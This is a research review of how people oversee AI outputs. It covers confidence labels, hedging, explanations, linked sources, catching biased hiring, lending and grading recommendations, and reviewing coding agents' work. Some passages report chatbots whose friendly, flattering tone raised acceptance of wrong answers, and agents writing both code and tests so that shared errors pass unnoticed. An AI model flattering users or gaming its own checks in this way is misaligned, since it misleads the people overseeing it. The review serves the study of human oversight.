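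Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the labels helped. On a four-point scale, they rated the usefulness of the advice 2.48 when its confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low. The ratings hardly depended on whether the label suited the advice (2.21 against 2.09). If a hospital asks its staff whether they find an AI's advice useful, their answers may therefore mostly reflect how confident the AI seems.

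### What people infer from a chatbot's wording

Chatbots seldom give a confidence figure, so people have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how inaccurate these judgments are. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users normally can't see. They then showed people the model's answers with its usual explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all long superseded.

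The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people's judgments. People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so even someone with a fair idea of a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This choice of questions is less likely to explain the gap in AUC.

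In a second experiment, the models began their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and gave long explanations, short ones or none. People's confidence followed the phrases, as it should. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for no explanation).

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. People's judgements of these responses were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most people didn't know the subject. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people changed the AI's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right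 on 39% of those questions. An overseer who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a way to find a better one, or permission to pass the case to someone who can.

Matching words to confidence also requires a model whose confidence reliably predicts its accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration should become a primary target in training and testing language models. It describes this as especially important for agents, which must repeatedly decide whether to act, check a result or ask for help.

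Everyday phrases convey confidence imprecisely. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people in its tests relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Reliance varied less predictably for phrases in between, at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's". All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between 52% and 68% may be due to chance. Developers can't assume that readers will distinguish 60% from 75% confidence when it is expressed in such phrases.

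*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hedges in AI answers on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right for four of the questions, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. In one group, half the AI answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". People in that group answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for people who saw the same answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

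The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong. The table shows the results, with d′ calculated from the published averages.

| Answers people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| Some hedged: those without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| Some hedged: those with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |

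People in the group that saw hedges accepted fewer hedged answers than unhedged ones, whether the answers were right or wrong, and detected errors about equally well in both. Yet they detected errors better than the group that saw no hedges, even in unhedged answers, probably because a few hedges reminded them to check the other answers too. These figures come from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, so this is still a hypothesis to test.

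Hedges did not make the AI's help worthwhile in this experiment. People without AI got 74% of the questions right, slightly more than the group with first-person hedges. On the four questions the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 65% of the time. Random hedges would also be a bad policy outside a laboratory, since people would eventually learn that the hedges mean nothing.

Tone can affect reliance too. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that got half of them right. Some people used a neutral chatbot, and others got the same answers with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to help further. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the friendly chatbot, after adjusting for differences in trust and other factors.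 Friendliness did not significantly change how often people found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because those who rejected its answer often picked another wrong one.

Having an answer available may make people less willing to admit that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which 44% of people without AI were willing to admit they didn't know, compared with 3% of those with AI advice. Accuracy was 27% without AI and 9% with it. Paying people for right answers raised the AI group's willingness to admit ignorance only to 8% and its accuracy only to 16%. For an overseer, "I don't know" is often the correct reading of an output, so an interface should make that answer easy to give.

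### Explanations and the cost of checking

Whether an explanation helps people see when a system has gone wrong depends on which qualities the explanation has. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and useful if it helps the reader achieve a goal such as making a better decision. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model could reject a loan application because of the applicant's postcode and then produce a sensible explanation about income.

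*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) cast doubt on the claim that explanations improve people's decisions with AI. Some earlier experiments had found that they did, but in many of them the AI was more accurate than the people, so greater agreement alone would have raised accuracy, as it did in the used-car experiment. Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as their participants, who judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions from the LSAT. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence brought no further gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they lowered the criterion for acceptance without improving error detection.

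Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people decide whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. An explanation could show the AI's route through the maze. When a maze was easy, people could solve it themselves and the explanation made little difference. When it was hard, tracing the marked route was much quicker than solving the maze, and people with the explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when offered a bonus for accuracy.

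If a system is right 95% of the time and a full check takes five minutes, an overseer who never misses an error still spends an average of 100 minutes checking for each one found. If the interface cuts each check to 30 seconds, the average falls to ten minutes. An overseer with a long queue might reasonably skip the five-minute checks but do the 30-second ones. If so, some of what looks like automation bias is a sensible response to an interface that makes checking slow, although the person whose case goes unchecked bears the consequences.

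Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, but highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's judgement does not. Fok and Weld added that most decisions are hard to verify whatever the explanation. For example, no explanation of a bail score can show a judge whether the defendant will miss a court date.

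This argument fits the experiments better than the older view that people just need more transparency. But it takes a slightly narrow view of what explanations are for. If the highlighted part of a chest X-ray is a hospital's label in the corner, the radiologist learns something important about the system, even if the diagnosis is right. A rejected loan applicant may need the reasons to contest them. Both uses depend on the explanation being faithful, however, which an overseer usually can't check.

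People may assume that a language model's explanations are faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine treated its explanations as at least partly faithful. Several people who knew more about language models firmly rejected that idea.

### Sources, contradictions and evidence on the screen

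If Fok and Weld are right, a link to a source should help more than an explanation, because it gives people something to check the answer against. Kim and colleagues tested this in their main experiment, in which 308 people answered difficult general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Each person saw answers from a fictional chatbot, half of them wrong, with an explanation, three sources, both or neither. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

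| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong and the false answers seemed more likely. Explanations raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but even with sources people were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

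One reason is that people rarely opened the sources. They did so about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never did. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time and followed the chatbot the other 63%. Those who saw sources but didn't open them answered correctly 24% of the time. People chose whether to open a source, so the difference may partly reflect who was more careful. The sources in the study were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of those that chatbots provide.

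Three of the chatbot's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. For example, it said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is just under half. People agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Readers needed no other source to spot the contradictions, but most missed or ignored them. With only three examples, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

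Making the evidence easier to reach seems to get more people to read it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, they could click to open two documents the system had used, on the same screen as the verdict. This time 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants accepted 73% of right verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 1.0.

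One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A document showed that the claim came from a shortened quotation, and that the full quotation said a windmill on a good site could repay the energy in three years or less. A reader could check the AI's verdict of "false" against the full quotation in a few seconds, without knowing how the AI worked.

The experiment had no group without documents, so it can't show how much the documents contributed to the success. Its task also differed from a normal decision, because people chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Someone who chose more research had not necessarily noticed an error. The comparison with the earlier experiment is still encouraging, since the main change was to put the evidence where people were already looking.

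Explanations had little effect on how often people accepted the verdicts, but they made people less likely to open all the documents. People did so 83% of the time without explanations, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Here, the explanations saved some reading without measurably harming decisions. They could do harm if they misdescribed the documents, because people who read only the explanation would not find out.

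The windmill verdict also shows how hard a confidence figure can be to read. The screen showed "False" with a certainty of 31%. Warren and colleagues had calculated certainty from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability between "true" and "false". If the figure was one minus the entropy in bits, the model put the chance of "false" at about 82%. A reader might reasonably take the same figure to mean a 31% chance of "false" and therefore a 69% chance of "true". Although people could not have known what the number meant, they accepted verdicts with low certainty less often than those with high certainty (47% against 63%).

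People may not check AI output even when they have good tools for doing so. The 199 people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment had a search button below the chatbot and could visit any website, and a browser extension recorded where they went. Of these, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person and hardly at all on the question. Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict better answers, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree. Consulting other AI tools did predict better answers, although people who consult them may differ in other ways.

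An organisation that wants every important output checked therefore can't just put a link beside each one. It could require overseers to mark the passage that supports an output before they accept it. That would take longer, and people might mark passages without thinking, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without noticing them.

### How to test whether people read an interface correctly

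The easiest test is to ask overseers a question about the output that has a known answer. In the earlier disease example, they could estimate how many of 100 flagged patients are ill. If most of them answer 90 instead of 15, they have mistaken sensitivity for the chance that a flagged patient has the disease. The designers could then replace "positive" with "about 15 in 100 patients with this result have the disease" and test the new wording on a new group.

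People who answer a quiz correctly may not apply that knowledge in their work, so a second test should look at decisions. Researchers could show the same file to different overseers and change one feature of the output. Raising a calibrated system's confidence from 60% to 90% should make overseers accept the output more often. Longer or friendlier text that adds no evidence should not affect acceptance. If acceptance rises from 60% to 75% when the explanation is twice as long, overseers are treating length as evidence. Detecting a change of that size reliably would take about 150 independent decisions with each version.

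When overseers misread explanations or sources, it also matters which step went wrong. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, and note that people can try to verify an answer and fail. Most studies measure only reliance and assume the earlier steps happened. An organisation could instead give overseers some outputs that the attached source contradicts, and record whether they doubted the output, opened the source, found the contradiction and changed their decision. It should also include correct outputs whose sources support them.

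The right fix would depend on the result. If few overseers open the source, designers can put the relevant passage on the screen. If overseers open it but miss the contradiction, they may need a shorter passage or more knowledge of the subject. If they find the contradiction and still accept the output, managers should ask whether overseers have the time and authority to reject it, because a clearer display is unlikely to help.

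## Do overseers notice and correct unfair outputs?

An overseer can read an output correctly, check it against the applicant's file and find nothing wrong, even though the output is part of an unfair pattern that no single file would show. In the earlier hiring example from Langer and colleagues, a system picked four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's selection rate was 75% of the men's. This fails the four-fifths rule, a common test of hiring tools that requires a ratio of at least 80%. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) illustrates the rule with a benefit that goes to 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants, a ratio of 74%, which also fails.

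### Why one file shows so little

Twenty applicants are too few to show whether the hiring system is unfair. If a system ignored sex and gave every applicant a 35% chance of being selected, the women's selection rate would still fall below 80% of the men's in about 36% of such groups, by luck. With 360 men and 360 women, that would happen about 1% of the time, and a statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between selection rates of 30% and 40%. A company with 20 applicants a month would need three years to collect that many.

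Having more applicants would not show whether the gap is unfair. Suppose four of the ten men and three of the ten women were qualified, and the system picked exactly those seven. It would fail the four-fifths rule even though it treated every qualified person alike. Now suppose four men and seven women were qualified, and the system picked all four of those men and four of those women. It would pass with a ratio of 100%, although it turned away three qualified women and no qualified men. Raghavan and Kim argue that the rule flags some acceptable practices and misses some discriminatory ones. They also point out that it is not itself a legal rule.

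Langer and colleagues therefore argue that an overseer has to choose a standard of fairness before they can detect unfairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* observes that the Act doesn't supply one. Two careful overseers could disagree about the same 20 applicants without either making a mistake.

People have the same difficulty with discrimination by other people. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but may not know how that official treats everyone else. The paper reports five studies, most of them about pay rises in a company. Participants learned a rule for who deserved a rise and then flagged the managers' decisions they suspected of bias. The rule gave them a way to check each decision, which real overseers often lack.

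Participants flagged decisions more readily when an employee had lost out, and when the decision matched what people expect of sex discrimination, such as a woman being refused a pay rise. These expectations changed how much evidence participants wanted before they suspected discrimination (the criterion, c). Whether an employee had lost out also had a large effect on the criterion, but only a small effect on how well participants told biased decisions from fair ones (d′). If overseers of AI behave similarly, they will be quick to suspect the kinds of unfairness they have heard about, sometimes wrongly, and slow to suspect others.

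### A wrong mark that teachers could see

Overseers can recognise some unfair outputs from a single case. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers received a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the exercise deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers were told that a colleague had proposed the mark, and others that an AI system had.

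When the proposed mark was three points too low, teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had proposed the mark, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the error was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5 points). When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no significant difference.

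Teachers corrected only about half of an obvious error, whoever had supposedly made it, and this is a larger problem than the 22% that has attracted the attention. If an AI system took three points off the work of every student from one ethnic group, teachers who behaved this way would reduce the disparity but not remove it. However, the experiment did not test bias against a group, and each teacher marked only one exercise. A teacher who repeatedly saw the same group lose marks might become suspicious.

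Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand because they thought the AI was competent. This is doubtful, because on average teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human grader, even when the mark was harsh.

### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

Overseers might correct an unfair system if someone told them what was wrong with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test of this by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which person in each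 pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done.

A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so a professional could see a double minus next to "Female" and disregard it.

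Professionals who used a generic, discriminatory AI gave its grades as much weight as others gave a fair AI's. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce the professionals' existing bias over nationality.

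The professionals often went against the AI. Even when its grades for two applicants were two points apart, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their choices still passed on its bias, even though they relied on it too little to benefit from its accuracy. A warning that made them reject more recommendations in general would not have fixed this, because they needed to discount only the part of the grade that came from sex or nationality.

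The professionals may not have wanted to correct the unfair outputs. The generic AI was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' tests (about 91% against 85%), and the professionals had money at stake. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness when these conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people can notice unfairness, since the researchers had pointed it out, but good evidence that noticing it may not be enough to make people correct it.

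### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave people less information about the AI and a harder pattern to spot. Their University of Washington study asked 528 online participants to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers had checked beforehand that the four qualified résumés were about equally good.

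The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. For the moderate bias, they copied the rate at which three real language models had favoured white candidates. For the severe bias, the AI recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show each qualified candidate's chance of selection.

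| AI recommendations | Participants gave white candidates two of the three places | Chance for each white candidate | Chance for each other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| Neutral | 49% | 74% | 76% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 95% | 55% |
| Moderately favour the others | 25% | 63% | 88% |
| Severely favour the others | 9% | 55% | 95% |

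In 90% of scenarios, the favoured group got two places instead of one, which news reports often misdescribe as people following the biased AI "up to 90% of the time". The effect is still large. With moderate bias, non-white candidates were selected at 71% of the rate for white candidates, which fails the four-fifths rule. The same people had treated the groups equally without AI. They reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly.

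People who called the AI's recommendations poor only partly resisted its bias. Within this group, those who saw it severely favour non-white candidates for well-paid jobs were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

But it isn't clear what these participants should have done differently in any single scenario. With four equally good candidates and three places, a recommendation is a reasonable tiebreaker, and the candidates' qualifications gave no reason to reject it. The experiment shows how a system's bias can affect the decisions of people who aren't biased themselves. Because each person saw only two scenarios with a biased AI, it doesn't show whether a recruiter would notice the bias after months of use.

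Wilson and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by having people first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they pair racial groups with words for high or low status. The study found shifts of about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Employers should therefore not rely on the test to reduce bias, although HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reported that bias fell by 13% when people took it first.

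### Overseers who add a bias of their own

Overseers can also make a fair system less fair. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 online workers estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each worker judged 25 real defendants, and about half of the workers also saw a risk score. The score improved predictions for Black and white defendants by similar proportions, but the workers who saw it would have been more accurate if they had copied it.

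Green and Chen then compared how participants used the score for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who had not seen it, participants moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When it was lower, its influence was the same for both races. Participants also set their own estimate above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants.

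The effect was smaller than these percentages suggest. On average, people's final estimates were 2.4 percentage points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. A difference of that size could still decide whether someone near a cut-off goes to jail.

Much of the difference arose because participants raised their estimates for people with more previous arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and Black defendants in the sample had more of these. Once Green and Chen controlled for these factors, a defendant's race did not significantly predict whether participants set their estimates above the score. But the score already took several of these factors into account, so participants counted them twice, which an overseer can do even while sincerely ignoring race. The radiologists made the same mistake with evidence from chest X-rays.

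Green and Chen found no significant relation between participants' ratings of the score's fairness and how fair it had been for the defendants they saw. They measured fairness by comparing how often the score wrongly rated Black and white defendants as high risk. About 70% of released defendants kept to the terms of their release, so each participant's comparison rested on 17 or 18 people across both races, too few for even a statistician to learn much. By a different standard, the score was fair overall, because its predictions were well calibrated.

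Overseers might also follow advice selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested this in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about a group, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. The researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find the effect. They suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but so is the simpler explanation that the effect is weaker or less consistent than it appeared in the first experiment.

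### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to choose which parents' claims to inspect for fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed the claims with the highest scores, but received no information about the reasons for those scores. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had to pay back large sums, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

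The human review did not stop this, and an official who wanted to stop it would have had trouble seeing the problem. Suppose that 10% of claims contain a paperwork mistake, whatever the parents' nationality, and that a model flags 4% of claims from foreign nationals and 1% from Dutch citizens. Officials who open the flagged files will find mistakes in 10% of the files from each group. Every mistake is real, so the work seems justified, but foreign parents are four times as likely to face an investigation. To see that, someone has to count the claims that the model didn't flag, which officials never receive.

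The model was only part of the cause. The authority often demanded the whole benefit back because of a small mistake, and that policy would have ruined families however the authority had chosen them. A reviewer who knew exactly why a file had a high score would still have had to apply the policy or find a superior willing to change it.

### Staff who reduced a disparity

Experience in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff who answer calls there about possible child abuse or neglect use a risk score to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they could compare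 the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. If staff had followed the algorithm's score alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the staff's actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they considered the family's whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not take into account.

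The gap could have narrowed without staff noticing the disparity. If they had set the score aside in half of the cases and treated Black and white families equally in those, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to 10. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better, since that depends on which children were in danger. But the result is evidence against the claim that human review always preserves a system's bias. It also shows why the source of an overseer's information matters. Wilson's participants had only equally good résumés and a recommendation, so they had little reason to go against the recommendation.

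*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters on Jobindex, a Danish job site where they can search more than 180,000 CVs and may use AI recommendations. According to a summary by NERDS, the Danish research group that published the work, recruiters' own lists of candidates were fairer to both sexes than those the AI made alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommended candidates first and then searched for more.

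Unlike Wilson's participants and the Dutch officials, these recruiters could add people the AI had left out. But recruiters who keep searching may differ from those who stop at the recommendations, or may be filling different kinds of jobs, so the comparison can't show that the order of work made the lists fairer.

### What totals reveal and what they hide

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for a human. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches the system and steps in when something looks unusual, and a person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its results in aggregate. Most of the people in these experiments were in the loop, where a disparity between groups is hardest to see. The table compares what a person in the loop can see with what a person reviewing aggregate results can see.

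| Problem | Overseer with one file | Reviewer with all the records |
|---|---|---|
| The system selects fewer women than men | Seldom visible | Visible with enough applicants |
| The system rejects more qualified women than qualified men | Seldom visible | Visible if someone establishes who was qualified |
| A mark contradicts the student's answers | Visible | Hidden in the average |
| An applicant has an unusual reason for a gap in employment | Visible if the file mentions it | Hidden in the average |
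| Overseers override the system more often for one group | Not visible | Visible |

The last row shows why the totals should be calculated twice, once for the system's recommendations and once for the final decisions. If an AI tool selects women at 95% of the men's rate but the final ratio is 75%, the employer should examine the overrides. If both ratios are 75%, the recruiters are passing on the system's disparity, and training them about their own prejudices would not address its source. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend reviewing overrides and regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias.

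New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias and the results are public, according to *BiasLab* (2026). However, auditing only the tool would miss any bias that recruiters add afterwards and overstate any bias that they correct.

Totals can show that a system probably rejected too many women, but not which ones, so they don't help a particular applicant unless the employer reopens the files. The company with 20 applicants a month would also have made three years of decisions before the gap was clear, and it would need far longer to compare smaller groups, such as older Black women. An employer can make these comparisons only if it has recorded each applicant's sex or ethnic origin.

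Software could give some of this wider view to an overseer who sees only one file. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes an automatic monitor that alerts the overseer to outputs that may be unfair. It might, for instance, change an applicant's sex, rerun the hiring system and report that the score had risen by ten points. This test would miss a system that penalised women indirectly, through career breaks or part-time work. According to the paper, the alerts should help people judge when to reject an output, but the professionals who saw a double minus next to "Female" had much the same help and did not use it.

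### An experiment with known unfairness

To settle whether overseers can correct unfair outputs, researchers would need to test professionals on realistic files, with a system whose unfairness they already know. Real workplaces seldom provide these conditions. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the University of Washington study, told HCAMag that getting real hiring data "is almost impossible". The right decisions are also usually unknown. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) explains that researchers can't compare people's error rates across groups without knowing the right decisions, and that expert panels that could supply them are expensive.

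A research team could pay such a panel once to decide which applicants were qualified in several hundred old job applications, with names and other signs of sex removed. Because the applications are old, no real applicant would lose a job. The researchers would then randomly assign a man's or a woman's name to each application, so that a difference in treatment could only come from the name. Recruiters would review these applications with recommendations from an AI system that the researchers had altered to reject some qualified women.

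One group of recruiters would see each file with the AI system's recommendation. A second would also see how the system scored the same file under a name of the other sex. A third would see running totals of the men and women that the system and the recruiter had selected. A fourth would work without AI, to show how fair the recruiters are on their own. Half of the recruiters in each AI group would get a written rule for when to override the system, because the professionals in the European study said they lacked one.

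The main results would be the share of unfair rejections recruiters reversed, the share of correct recommendations they wrongly changed, and the final selection rates of qualified men and women. If recruiters using the usual display reversed 30% of unfair rejections, the researchers would need about 160 such rejections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. They would need more than that because decisions by the same recruiter tend to be similar.

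If the first group reversed most of the unfair rejections without changing many correct recommendations, ordinary case-by-case review would be a safeguard against unfairness. If only the second or third group did, employers would have to give overseers comparisons or totals. If recruiters saw the disparity but corrected it only when they had the written rule, the problem would be their instructions. If no group reversed more than a few, employers would have to find and remove the unfairness before recruiters saw the system's recommendations.

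## Oversight of AI agents and of judgement calls with no known right answer

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Someone who oversees an agent may have to review hours of work at once, whereas the overseers in the hiring and lending experiments looked at a few applicants at a time. A manager might ask an agent to analyse sales data and, an hour later, receive a report whose conclusion depends on hundreds of steps the manager did not see.

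The amount of detail an agent shows affects which mistakes the manager can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in a single command, but showing them every command may cause them to miss the one that matters among hundreds. Reviewing 400 steps at 15 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and the person might be able to do the work unaided in that time.

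Some of those steps have no right answer. Suppose a programme for farmers raises crop yield per hectare by 5% but also raises costs per hectare by 4%, so that yield per dollar rises by only about 1%. An organisation that wants a productivity gain of at least 3% would expand the programme if it measured yield per hectare and end it if it measured yield per dollar. A competent analyst could defend either measure. An analyst who accepts the agent's choice is neither over-relying nor under-relying on the agent, because both terms assume a right answer, even though the choice decides what happens to the programme.

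### How developers review and approve agents' work

Most of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from software development. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers configured the agent before giving it a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the code afterwards. Much of this oversight happens before there is any output to accept or reject, so the usual reliance rates would not measure it.

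Developers found the agents' code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A test covers only the situations its writer thought of. Code that calculates refunds might pass every test on full refunds and still get partial ones wrong. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

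Engineers say they check AI output. Anthropic (2025), which makes the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They described checking the agent's output, particularly in complex or high-stakes work, and preferred to delegate tasks whose results they could check easily. Some worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise the agent. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 119 software practitioners, who turned to language models before documentation or colleagues but said they still verified the answers.

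People's statements that they check a system's output are weak evidence that the checks work, as Mosier's study of airline pilots showed. A developer can read every line of a program without noticing its errors.

Usage records show what people do rather than what they say. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

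Anthropic interprets the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a person who approves each action has little reason to interrupt, so interruptions would rise as users stopped doing so, even if they were no more watchful. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody counted the mistakes that users failed to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have already been different, when they started, from those who gave up earlier.

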